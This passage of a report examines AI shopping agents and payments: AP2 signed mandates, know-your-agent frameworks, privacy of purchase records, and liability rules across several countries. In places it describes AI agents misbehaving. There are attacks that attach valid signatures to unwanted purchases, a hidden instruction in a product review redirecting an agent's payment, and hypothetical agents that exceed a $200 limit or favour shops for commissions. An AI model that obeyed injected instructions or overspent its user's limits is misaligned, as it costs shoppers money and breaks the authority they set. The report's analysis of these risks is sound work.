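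The ratings also assume that nobody has added defences. The team used its own test system because it found no complete public deployment of AP2, and it didn't test whether a card network or issuer would have stopped the payments. The attacks show that valid signatures can accompany a purchase the user didn't want, but not how often this would happen in real shops.

### Agreeing on which agents to trust

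A shop that accepts several kinds of payment may have to check the same agent in several ways. On 9 September 2026, Ant International, Visa and Mastercard announced a plan to reduce this work, according to PYMNTS's *Visa and Mastercard Team With Ant on Know Your Agent Framework* (2026). The name "know your agent" refers to the "know your customer" rules that make banks verify who their clients are. In *Know your agent*, Gordon (2026) reports that the president of Ant Digital Technologies, part of Ant Group, warned that verifying agents will be the financial industry's next compliance challenge.

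The three companies want a common way to identify agents, but each will keep its own risk controls, as The Straits Times (2026) reports in *Visa, Mastercard and Ant International team up on AI agent trust framework*. A digital wallet could then recognise an agent that Visa had already vetted and still decline its payment. *Ant International, Visa, Mastercard work to make agentic protocols interoperable* (McConvey, 2026) describes the aim as simpler payments for agent platforms, marketplaces and service providers.

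This suits the networks commercially because they compete on fraud detection and, as Adams reported, each has its own products for managing agents' risks. Shared identification would spare AI companies some duplicate integration work, but it wouldn't give issuers a single standard for approving agent payments.

Tests of these checks continued in November. *Know-Your-Agent Testing Targets Agentic Payment Fraud* (Daly, 2026) covers pilots by Visa, BILL, Billtrust and JPMorgan's Kinexys unit. BILL and Billtrust mainly handle payments between businesses, where a company can set up its suppliers and agents in advance. A consumer's agent may visit a shop that neither it nor its user has dealt with before, so success in these pilots may not carry over to shopping.

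The FIDO Alliance is working on the shopper's consent. Google has handed AP2 to the alliance, whose working groups on payments and agent authentication will continue developing the specification. Shikiar also lists Mastercard's own framework, Verifiable Intent, among the industry's contributions to open standards. In his World Economic Forum article, he writes that people should be able to withdraw an agent's permission at any time.

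AP2 is weakest on letting shoppers withdraw their authorisation. It advises agents to give users a way to manage active mandates, and to let mandates expire as soon as the task allows. Its sample mandate lasts an hour. But a shopper who signed through a separate wallet has no standard way to cancel the mandate in that wallet. The agent may need until Friday to find the running shoes, and a shopper who stops trusting it before then may have to rely on that same agent to stop.

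European digital identity wallets could improve the signature by letting a shopper sign a mandate with a credential that didn't come from the AI company. *EUDI Wallet provides baseline target for standards to enable agentic commerce* (McConvey, 2026) reports that FIDO and WE BUILD, a European project testing such wallets, see them as a foundation for trust in agents.

### Whether the protocols work together

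Many of these protocols do different jobs, so one purchase can use several of them. An agent could identify itself to the shoe shop with Visa's protocol, fill the basket through the Universal Commerce Protocol, and prove the shopper's permission with AP2. AP2 also has sample code for x402, a protocol for stablecoin payments. Visa and Mastercard based the way they identify agents on Web Bot Auth, a method that Cloudflare proposed for signing web requests.

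Others overlap. OpenAI and Google back different checkout protocols, while AP2 and Verifiable Intent are both meant to prove what a shopper allowed. Visa's first specifications apply only to its own network, but Help Net Security's *Visa’s Trusted Agent Protocol sets new standard for secure agentic transactions* reports that Visa plans to align them with OpenAI's protocol and x402.

New groups keep forming to develop standards. PYMNTS's *Meta and Sierra Build Standard for How Personal Agents Interact With Businesses* (2026) lists Shopify, Stripe and Walmart among the companies developing that standard, and all three already work with OpenAI on shopping. PYMNTS's *AI Competitors Team to Prevent Agentic Fragmentation* (2026) reports that competing AI companies were cooperating on shared protocols in November, which suggests that the existing protocols have not yet solved the problem.

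PYMNTS's *The Alphabet Soup of Agentic Standards* (2026) advises merchants not to wait for a single standard to win, because probably none will. That is sensible for Walmart, which can afford to support several protocols, but a small shoe shop will probably support whatever its payment company or website software includes.

AP2 also lets the agent use an ordinary checkout if a shop doesn't support mandates. The shopper still gets the shoes, but the issuer has no more evidence of what the shopper authorised than it had before AP2 existed.

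### How much of the banks' list exists

The banks' requests are at very different stages.

| What the banks want | What exists | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure when an agent is involved | Signed web requests and labels on agent payments | Any label on a payment when an agent enters an ordinary card number and doesn't identify itself |
| Openness about the agent's choice | A signed record of what it chose | The reasons, including any commission |
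| Secure payments | Tokens for one agent, with spending limits | Use of those tokens by every agent |
| A record from instruction to outcome | Mandates and receipts for the permission, basket and payment | The shopper's words, the pages the agent read, delivery and refunds |
| Privacy | Ways to show each company only the fields it needs | Common rules on storage and deletion |
| Interoperability | Links between some protocols | One record that every issuer can read |
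| Consumer choice | Common ways to identify an agent | Any duty on a shop to accept it |

Payment security is the furthest along, since tokens are already in commercial use. The audit record exists mainly as a specification, and nobody could have produced a set of signed mandates for most agent purchases in 2026. Google's agents placed few orders in late November, and AP2's documentation describes users fully delegating purchases "in the near future".

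The banks could speed this up. A bank that issues cards could give its customers a credential for signing mandates and agree to read the mandates in a dispute. Shops would then have a good reason to collect them, because even a small shop would know that the issuer had promised to look at the evidence it paid to produce.

### What a complete record would reveal

AP2 records the goods and the payment separately. The shop sees what was ordered, while the payment companies see the amount and the shop. If somebody disputes the order, an investigator can match the two records using the hash they share.

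The agent can also hide parts of a mandate. Suppose the shopper approved two models at four shops. The agent replaces each entry with a hash, then reveals only the model it is buying and the shop selling it. The shop can confirm that both were on the approved list without learning which competitors the shopper was considering. The Trusted Surface may also add decoy hashes so the shop can't count the alternatives.

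Hashes alone would not keep these entries secret. A shop with 50,000 products could calculate the hash of every product code in moments and look for a match. AP2 therefore requires the software to add random data, called a salt, to each entry before hashing it. Aviv and colleagues list weak salts, which could let someone link a person's purchases, among the threats.

The separation also depends on different companies doing different jobs. AP2 allows one company to run the agent, the wallet, the shop and the payment processing, and that company would see everything. Even a shop that only processes its own payments could learn the shopper's $119.99 limit from the Payment Mandate. This would be too late to change the price of these shoes, but the shop could keep the figure for next time.

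A record that met the banks' full request would also include the shopper's own words, such as a mention of a recent ankle operation. Those words could help settle a dispute about the wrong model, but they could reach an insurer or employer if the record leaked.

Keeping the record longer makes it more useful but also more dangerous. A customer may dispute a payment months after the purchase, so someone has to keep the evidence until then. Aviv and colleagues note that rules requiring companies to delete personal data can destroy the evidence a dispute needs. A reasonable compromise would be to keep records until the deadline for disputes, but delete them earlier when the shopper marks a purchase as sensitive and accepts that they may be unable to contest it.

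The mandate also doesn't have to contain the conversation. The Trusted Surface could add a salted hash of Monday's message, and the shopper could keep the message. In a dispute, the shopper would reveal only that message, and the issuer would check it against the hash. Neither the AI company nor the shopper could rewrite the request afterwards. AP2 allows extra fields like this, though companies would have to agree on how to use them. The shopper would also have to keep the message safe, because the hash alone can't show what they asked for.

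## Who bears the loss when an agent's purchase goes wrong

A signed mandate can show what a shopper allowed, but it doesn't determine who bears the loss when the agent gets something wrong. The banks said in September that customers were unsure whether they would be protected and whom they could turn to. Their uncertainty is reasonable, because liability depends on how the agent paid, where the shopper lives, and whether the law treats the agent's payment as the shopper's own. No reported court decision settles that last point for AI agents.

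A shopper who receives the wrong goods should contact the shop first, but if they see a payment they never agreed to, they should call their bank at once, because waiting can increase their share of the loss. In both cases they should also tell the agent's operator, which can disconnect the card and has the record of the conversation.

Some of a shopper's protections come from the law, and a bank can't remove them in its terms. The card networks add chargebacks and other protections through their own rules, which they can change. AI companies' refund guarantees are voluntary, and a company can drop its guarantee for future purchases at any time.

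### One $200 limit and four failures

Suppose an American shopper tells an agent to buy wireless headphones for no more than $200. The agent might buy a $200 wired pair by mistake, or a wireless pair for $260. It might pay $200 to a fake shop. Or a criminal might take over the agent and spend $200 on something else.

| What went wrong | Credit card | Debit card | Bank transfer | Stablecoin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
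| The agent chose a wired pair | The shop's returns policy | The shop's returns policy | The shop's returns policy | The shop's returns policy |
| The agent spent $260 | Probably the shopper's loss, but untested | Probably the shopper's loss, but untested | Probably the shopper's loss, but untested | The shopper's loss |
| A fake shop sent nothing | A legal right to dispute the charge | A chargeback under network rules | Usually the shopper's loss | The shopper's loss |
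| A criminal took over the agent | At most $50, if the payment counts as unauthorised | Usually $50 or $500, on the same condition | Usually $50 or $500, on the same condition | Usually the shopper's loss |

The purchase of the wired headphones is the hardest to fix through a bank, whatever the payment method. The shop described them correctly and delivered them, so the shopper's complaint is about the agent. If the shop had listed a wireless pair and sent a wired one, a credit card customer could dispute the charge.

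That right comes from Regulation Z, the federal rule on consumer credit, which covers goods that never arrive or differ from what the shop agreed to send. The customer has to write to the card issuer within 60 days of the first statement showing the charge. The same rules should apply whether a person or an agent placed the order.

Federal law has no equivalent for debit cards. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) reports that speakers at a November conference of The Clearing House, a payments company owned by large banks, discussed how credit and debit cards give shoppers different grounds for disputing an agent's purchase. A shopper who lets an agent pick between cards may not realise that the choice affects their rights.

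### What American law counts as unauthorised

Regulation E covers debit cards and most electronic transfers from personal bank accounts, though not traditional wire transfers. It treats a transfer as unauthorised if someone other than the customer started it without actual authority and the customer did not benefit from it.

A customer who reports a stolen card or password within two business days of learning about the theft can lose at most $50. After that, the limit rises to $500. Someone who ignores a bank statement for more than 60 days can also lose whatever a thief takes after the 60th day, with no upper limit.

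For credit cards, Regulation Z caps the customer's loss from unauthorised use at $50. The test is whether the person using the card had "actual, implied, or apparent authority". Under both rules, the bank must prove that the customer authorised the payment.

These limits apply only to unauthorised payments, and Regulation E has an exception that could easily cover AI agents. If a customer gives someone a card or access code, that person's transfers count as authorised until the customer tells the bank to stop allowing them. Under the official commentary on the rule, the customer is fully liable even if that person, such as a family member or co-worker, goes beyond what the customer allowed. If a court treated an agent the same way, the shopper would be liable for the whole $260, including the $60 over the limit.

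Credit card law has produced similar results when one person lets another use a card. In *Martin v. American Express* (1978), a man had lent his card to a business associate and told him to charge no more than $500, but the associate charged about $5,300. An Alabama appeals court held that the $50 cap on his liability didn't apply because the cardholder had chosen to let the associate use the card. An agent that spends $260 on a $200 instruction closely resembles that associate, but a state court's decision about two people doesn't bind other courts in cases about software.

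The requirement that the customer get no benefit could also cause trouble. The Consumer Bankers Association's *Agentic AI Payments* (2026) cites a 2001 Connecticut case in which a cardholder was paid $25 a month to let someone else be a secondary user of his account. He couldn't claim unauthorised use, even though a third person might have made the charges. A shopper who keeps the $260 headphones has arguably benefited too, and may find the charge harder to dispute, especially after using them.

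Regulation E refers to a transfer started by a "person" other than the consumer, and defines a person as a human being or an organisation, which leaves out software. A court could decide that the shopper gave access to the company that runs the agent, or that the agent is a tool, like a browser, and the shopper made the payment. Either way, the shopper would probably have to pay the $260 charge.

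A shopper whose agent has been taken over has a better case. Under the commentary, a transfer is unauthorised when a thief obtained the card or code through fraud or robbery, and stealing the login to an agent account is very similar. A hidden instruction in a product review is harder to classify, because nobody stole anything and the shopper's own agent sent the payment. The bank could compare the agent to an employee who has permission to use the company card and is tricked into making a payment.

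A payment token could strengthen the shopper's position. If the card network or issuer has recorded a $200 limit and approves $260 anyway, the bank would struggle to argue that it couldn't have known about the limit. It would have no such notice of a limit the shopper only typed into a chat. No court or federal regulator has said whether this difference would change who pays.

### The Consumer Bankers Association's reading of the gap

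The Consumer Bankers Association calls the exception in Regulation E a "trap". It warns in a white paper that sharing a password or digital key with an agent may count as handing over access, which could leave the customer with the full loss if the agent exceeds its authority. It says the position for credit cards is "at best, unclear".

The association represents retail banks, and 83% of its members are financial institutions with more than $10 billion in assets. Its members would pay less if courts read the exception broadly. They also earn interchange on card payments, which gives them a reason to stress how little protection stablecoins offer. Still, the white paper says that customers could be left with costly mistakes, and its reading of the exception matches the official commentary.

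Its proposed remedy deserves more suspicion. The association argues that new laws are unlikely and may be unnecessary, and suggests that the industry write private rules for agent payments, like those of the card networks. Banks would help write these rules, which can be much quicker to change than a statute. But customers would have less say, and the rules would bind only companies that joined.

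Google, Stripe and the National Consumer Law Center took part in the symposium behind the white paper, but their participation didn't imply endorsement. The association says the paper doesn't represent a consensus.

### How far card-network rules go

The main American card networks promise that customers won't pay for unauthorised transactions, which removes the $50 or $500 that the law would let a bank charge. The networks also let debit card customers dispute goods that never arrived or turned out to be counterfeit, so in practice a debit card holder has a fair chance of recovering $200 spent at a fake shop.

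These promises don't settle whether the shopper authorised an agent's payment. If the bank concludes that the shopper gave the agent permission, zero liability doesn't apply. The shopper then needs another reason for a chargeback, and the agent's bad choice is a weak one when the shop delivered what the agent ordered.

The payment processor Worldpay describes liability as unsettled in *Agentic commerce liability is still being written*. Mastercard, whose own dispute rules rest on traditional assumptions about intent, authentication and liability, also says those assumptions no longer hold when agents act for people.

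In American Banker's *Why JPMorgan Payments has been 'pretty quiet' on agentic commerce*, Prashant Sharma, who runs biometrics and identity services at JPMorgan Payments, expects fully autonomous purchases to appear first on merchants' websites, through the merchants' own agents. Liability would be simpler there. If a shop's agent sold wired headphones to someone who had asked for wireless ones, the same company would have made the mistake and taken the money. But the shopper would lose the benefit of an agent that compares shops.

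### American banks rewrite their terms

In November 2026 several large American banks moved to make their customers bear losses from agents. Wells Fargo's *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement* tells customers that the bank may treat requests from an outside AI tool as if they came from the customer. Faisal (2026), in *Wells Fargo's New Rule*, quotes stronger language from the agreement, which says the agent's transactions are "deemed to have been initiated and authorized directly by you, without further verification". He says the agreement covers about 70 million digital banking customers. PYMNTS's *Wells Fargo Tells Customers They Are Responsible for AI Agents* (2026) reported the change on 24 November, the day it took effect.

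Under Citi's new terms, a customer who gives an outside agent access is responsible for everything the agent does, even after somebody hacks it, according to 송 (2026), in *씨티은행, AI 에이전트가 해킹당해도 고객 책임…JP모건·PNC 이어 약관 고쳤다*. JPMorgan Chase, PNC, Citizens and Bank of America have also changed their terms, the article reports. Of these banks, only Bank of America signed the September paper, in which six banks complained that customers didn't know whether they were protected.

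The Electronic Fund Transfer Act, which Regulation E implements, bars agreements that waive a consumer's rights under it. If a court decides that a hijacked agent's transfer is unauthorised, Citi can't use its clause to make the customer pay more than the Act allows. If the court decides that the customer authorised the transfer, the bank has little need for the clause. The clause may mainly affect customers who read it, believe they have no rights and never complain.

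Wells Fargo's clause is also narrower than some headlines suggest. *Major Banks Warn Customers Could Be Liable For AI Mistakes* (Michelle, 2026) describes the general warning to customers, but the clause is in an online banking agreement, which mainly governs what happens when an agent logs in to an account. If Muse buys headphones from a shop with a credit card, the card agreement and Regulation Z matter more.

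The banks have a reasonable argument for holding customers responsible in some cases, because they can't supervise an agent they didn't choose, and a customer who hands over a full banking password has taken a serious risk. The argument is weaker when the agent belongs to the bank. Colliander (2026), in *Bankerna*, notes that several of these banks are building their own AI assistants. Wells Fargo's update also holds customers responsible when someone they have allowed into an account acts through the bank's own AI tools. If one of those tools misread an instruction, the bank would be best able to fix it.

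Lawyers expect these disputes to reach court, according to Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom*. A participant at the Consumer Bankers Association's symposium worried that early cases with unusual facts would produce bad law, for instance if the first customer to sue had ignored six months of bank statements.

### Consent and refunds in Britain and the European Union

British and EU shoppers have a much simpler remedy for the wired headphones. They can generally cancel an online purchase of goods from a business within 14 days of delivery without giving a reason, so they can also return the pair that cost too much. The shop has to refund the price and standard delivery, though the shopper may have to pay to send the parcel back. The right doesn't depend on the payment method, so it legally covers even a stablecoin purchase, provided the shopper can find the seller.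 The United States has no general right like this for online purchases.

Payment rules matter more when the shop is fake or a criminal is in control. Britain's Payment Services Regulations 2017 and the EU's 2015 payment services directive both treat a payment as authorised only if the customer consented to it in the way agreed with the bank. A bank's record that somebody used the card correctly does not by itself prove consent.

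If the payment was unauthorised, the bank normally has to refund it by the end of the next business day. A customer whose card is lost or stolen may have to bear up to £35 of the loss in Britain or €50 in the EU. Customers who were grossly negligent can have to bear more, but in Britain they generally bear none of the loss when a thief uses the card for an online purchase. Under the Consumer Credit Act 1974, a credit card customer isn't liable for another person's use of the card unless that person was acting, or should be treated as acting, as the customer's agent. Parliament meant a human agent, and nobody knows yet how a court would apply those words to Muse.

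British and EU customers could still lose a dispute over the extra $60. The Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles complaints against British financial companies, has sometimes treated payments as authorised when a customer gave another person their card and PIN and that person overspent. A separate rule might help. If a customer agreed to a payment through a shop without knowing the exact amount, the bank must refund it when the amount is more than they could reasonably have expected. Hotels and car-hire firms often charge cards this way. No one has tested whether the rule would cover an agent that ignored a spending limit.

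Strong customer authentication prevents some of these disputes. For many online payments, British and EU banks must check at least two kinds of proof, such as possession of a phone and a fingerprint. The approval must be tied to the amount and the recipient, so a shopper who sees "$260" on the bank's screen can refuse. If the bank should have asked for this approval but didn't, it generally can't make an honest customer pay for an unauthorised transaction.

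An agent that buys while its user is asleep can't get their fingerprint to approve the payment. The shopper could approve a spending limit in advance, but regulators haven't made clear how specific that approval must be to cover a later purchase by an AI agent. If the shopper lets the agent read one-time codes from their texts, the purchase will pass the bank's check, but that is weak evidence that the shopper consented. In *Agentic commerce will be won on trust, not automation*, Farley advises banks to begin with purchases that the customer confirms. He is a sales director at BPC, which sells payment software to banks, but his advice also makes legal sense.

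A fake shop brings out the largest differences between payment methods.

| How the British shopper paid the fake shop | Main protection | Its weak point |
|---|---|---|
| Credit card | Section 75 of the Consumer Credit Act, or a chargeback | A middleman in the payment can defeat a section 75 claim |
| Debit card | A chargeback under network rules | The shopper has no equivalent of section 75 |
| Bank transfer | A scam refund from the bank | The bank can deduct up to £100 |
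| Stablecoin | A claim against the seller | The seller has usually disappeared |

Section 75 makes the card issuer jointly responsible for a seller's breach of contract or false statements when the item costs more than £100 and no more than £30,000. The headphones cost about £150, so they qualify. EU countries have their own rules on credit linked to purchases, so a shopper there may have to rely more on a chargeback.

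For bank transfers, the British scheme splits the cost of a refund between the bank that sent the money and the one that received it. Refunds normally arrive within five business days. The bank can deduct up to £100, so a shopper who lost £150 could get back only £50. It can also refuse a refund if the customer was grossly negligent, unless the customer was vulnerable. Farley cites figures from the banking trade body UK Finance that purchase scams made up 71% of British scam-transfer cases in 2024, so a fake headphone shop is close to the typical case.

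The scheme is designed for cases in which a criminal deceives a customer into paying. If the shopper saw the fake shop's name and approved the transfer, they were deceived like any other victim. If the agent chose the shop and paid without asking, a bank might argue that nobody deceived the shopper. Denying the claim would be harsh on someone whose only mistake was to trust the agent, and the regulator could prevent this with a short clarification.

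The EU has no general refund right of this kind for people tricked into approving a transfer. Banks in the euro area must check whether the recipient's name matches the account before sending the money. This can expose a crude impostor, but a fraudster may have a business account in a matching name, and the check only helps if the agent stops when the bank reports a mismatch. EU negotiators agreed in November 2025 on new payment rules with wider refunds for customers deceived by criminals posing as their bank. Those rules did not yet apply in late 2026, and the wider refunds would not cover a customer deceived by a fake headphone shop.

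### Australia

Commonwealth Bank of Australia's customers rely partly on the ePayments Code, a voluntary code that most Australian banks have signed and are bound by. It protects customers against unauthorised payments, but a payment made with the customer's knowledge and consent doesn't count as unauthorised. A customer who voluntarily shares a passcode can also be liable for the resulting loss. An Australian who gives an agent their banking password therefore faces much the same problem as an American.

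Australia's Parliament passed a Scams Prevention Framework in February 2025 to put duties on banks, telecoms companies and digital platforms. Victims can seek compensation from a company that failed in those duties, but they don't get the near-automatic refund that victims in Britain do. Australian consumer law requires a remedy for faulty or misdescribed goods, but it gives no general right to return a working product because an agent misunderstood the request.

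### When an agent picks the weaker payment method

The banks warned that agents might steer users towards payment methods with weaker protection. An agent could do this just by following the shopper's instructions. If the shopper has asked for the lowest total price, and a shop takes $2 off for paying in stablecoins, the agent may choose stablecoins.

A shop might pay about $4 in fees on a $200 card purchase. If it offers $2 off for paying another way, it splits the saving with the shopper, who gives up the chance to dispute the $200 through the card. The discount is a bad deal for the shopper if more than one such purchase in 100 would otherwise have ended in a full refund through the card. It may make more sense at a shop the customer has used for years than at one that appeared last week.

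American law gives stablecoin users little protection when a purchase goes wrong. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed in January 2025 to apply Regulation E to some stablecoin accounts, but withdrew the proposal that May. The GENIUS Act, the US stablecoin law of July 2025, mostly covers the reserves behind the coins and their redemption for dollars, and it doesn't give shoppers a right to a chargeback if a shop sends nothing.

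A shopper can also lose protection without leaving the card networks. An agent might switch from a credit card to a debit card, or pay through a wallet that buys from the shop and charges the customer separately. In Britain, the wallet company's involvement can break the link between card issuer and seller that section 75 requires. Purchases made with one-time card numbers, like those Muse uses, may also lose this protection, depending on who issued the number and whether the purchase still counts as a credit card payment.

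An agent could use the shopper's best-protected payment method by default, and switch only after showing the saving and the lost right together. The notice could be short enough for a phone screen, such as "Save $2, but you can't dispute this payment." Banning agents from steering shoppers to less-protected methods would go too far, since some shoppers prefer to save the $2.

### What AI companies promise

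Most AI companies' standard terms give shoppers little help with a bad purchase. OpenAI's US terms of use that took effect in December 2024 provided the service "as is" and capped the company's liability at the greater of $100 or what the user had paid for the service over the previous 12 months. To recover any money up to that cap, a shopper would still have to show that OpenAI was liable.

Suing over $200 is rarely worthwhile. Participants at the Consumer Bankers Association's symposium thought product liability law might cover harmful agents, but doubted that many people would bring small claims. Many online services also require customers to settle disputes through arbitration and bar them from joining class actions. A company whose agent overspends by $60 on thousands of orders may therefore never face a case large enough to attract a lawyer.

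British shoppers have somewhat better rights on paper, because a business providing a service to consumers must use reasonable care and skill and can't exclude that duty in its terms. The EU's new product liability rules expressly cover software placed on the market from 9 December 2026. They compensate for injury, damaged property and lost data, so they wouldn't help someone whose only loss was paying for the wrong headphones.

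Voluntary guarantees can be more useful than any of these rights. Link's free returns on eligible Muse purchases spare the shopper an argument about whether the agent had authority to buy. But Link provides these returns as the wallet, and they aren't part of a general promise by Meta to pay for Muse's mistakes, so a shopper whose agent pays some other way may not have them.

AI companies might find that a broader guarantee pays for itself. In Worldpay's research, half of consumers said fraud protections would make them trust agent shopping more. Suppose an agent overspends on one purchase in 1,000, by an average of $60. Refunding the excess would cost the company an average of six cents per purchase. If the agent overspent on one purchase in ten, the guarantee would cost $6 per purchase, and the company would have a strong reason to fix the agent.

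### Who should pay

At the conference PYMNTS covered, a New York enforcement attorney said AI providers should bear the loss when their software exceeds its instructions. This is one panelist's view and has no legal force. Under that rule, the AI provider would bear the loss on the $260 headphones, because the agent broke the limit the shopper had set.

Each possible choice would change how the parties behave.

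| Who pays | What they would have reason to do | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The AI company | Enforce limits and test its agent before release | It asks for approval constantly, or raises its prices |
| The merchant | Describe goods accurately and make returns easy | Small shops refuse agents altogether |
| The card issuer | Improve its checks and offer tokens with limits | It declines honest purchases by agents |
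| The shopper | Set limits and read the approval screen | The AI company has little reason to fix mistakes |

Making one party pay for every loss would be a mistake. An AI company can stop its agent from spending $260, but it can't make an honest shop's courier deliver. A merchant can describe headphones accurately and not know that the customer wanted a wireless pair. If the AI company had to refund every purchase a shopper regretted, some shoppers would change their minds and falsely blame the agent.

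A sensible rule would assign each loss to whoever could most easily have prevented it. The AI company would pay when its agent broke a recorded limit or followed a hidden instruction. The issuer would refund a payment above a limit it had agreed to enforce, and the merchant would remain responsible for goods that were missing or misdescribed. A shopper who approved the exact item and price would have to use the ordinary returns process. Signed mandates could provide much of the evidence, but a shopper shouldn't automatically lose a dispute because the AI company never produced one.

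The issuer should refund the customer first and recover the money from the AI company afterwards. Otherwise the shopper could wait months for a $200 refund while the companies argue over who is responsible. Card networks are well placed to organise this because they already make banks and merchants follow common dispute rules. They would need to extend those rules to AI companies, and even then the rules may not cover agents that type ordinary card numbers into websites.

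Another idea from the symposium was state licensing of AI providers, with bonds to cover customers' losses. A bond would help customers if a small operator went bankrupt, but licensing could also keep small operators out of the market. The Consumer Bankers Association notes that money transmitters can spend more than $1 million and two years getting licences across the country.

Another participant proposed a disputes system like the one for American credit reports, in which a customer could see the data behind an agent's decision and challenge it. This would help a shopper find out whether the agent had misread "wireless". But the process might take longer than returning the headphones, and companies would resist revealing how their systems work.

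Participants also discussed a ban on kickbacks, modelled on American law for mortgage-related services. It would cover agents that take a commission to favour a more expensive shop. Ordinary refund rules tend to miss the resulting loss because the agent followed every instruction. Certification by an industry body could come sooner than either proposal. Shops or card networks could refuse agents that failed its tests, but the companies writing the tests might be lenient towards their own products.

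Only a small minority at the symposium favoured new legislation. But if agents spread quickly while the gap in Regulation E stays open, customers will pay for the mistakes that eventually lead lawmakers to act.

### What regulators have said in 2026

In January the Consumer Bankers Association wrote that federal regulators and most state regulators had issued no specific guidance on agent payments and showed no sign of doing so soon. Existing law still gives regulators some power. For example, the Federal Trade Commission can act against a company that deceives customers about whose interests its agent serves.

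Regulators responded more quickly to the banks' new terms. On 7 December, PYMNTS's *Regulators Take Closer Look at Banks’ Agentic AI Policies* (2026) reported that regulators were examining how banks assign liability for agents. A day later, PYMNTS's *California Scrutinizes Bank Terms That Put AI Agent Losses on Customers* (2026) said California was looking at whether major banks were unfairly shifting losses to customers who let agents into their accounts. The inquiry may end without a finding or any action, but it examines the banks' own terms, which are the part of the problem they control.

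Albu reports that Bank of America told CNBC in October it would keep its limits on agents' access to deposits until it had worked out who is ultimately liable for payments that AI authorises. It is also working with agent providers to prevent cases in which customers can't trace money an agent has moved.

Britain's Financial Conduct Authority published a roadmap to 2030 for wider sharing of financial data. Farley says the roadmap links this sharing to stronger authentication and consent. Neither authentication nor consent would decide who refunds a bad purchase. Even so, 72% of British retailers surveyed by The Payments Association were preparing or planning for agent purchases, although they didn't agree on who pays for disputed ones.

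The Asia-Pacific working group launched in November plans to examine liability and redress. According to Bacudo, it will also examine how a merchant can confirm that an agent is acting within its mandate. The group aims for compatible, though not identical, rules across its six markets. It plans to submit non-binding recommendations in 2027 to APEC, the forum for Pacific economies.

The group's advisory committee consists of HSBC, Mastercard, PayPal, Amazon, J.P. Morgan and the payment companies Hello Clever and Unlimit, with no consumer organisation. The members know how payments fail, and several would save money if somebody else had to cover the losses. The group says it will consult widely, and it should start with people who have tried to recover small losses, such as $200.
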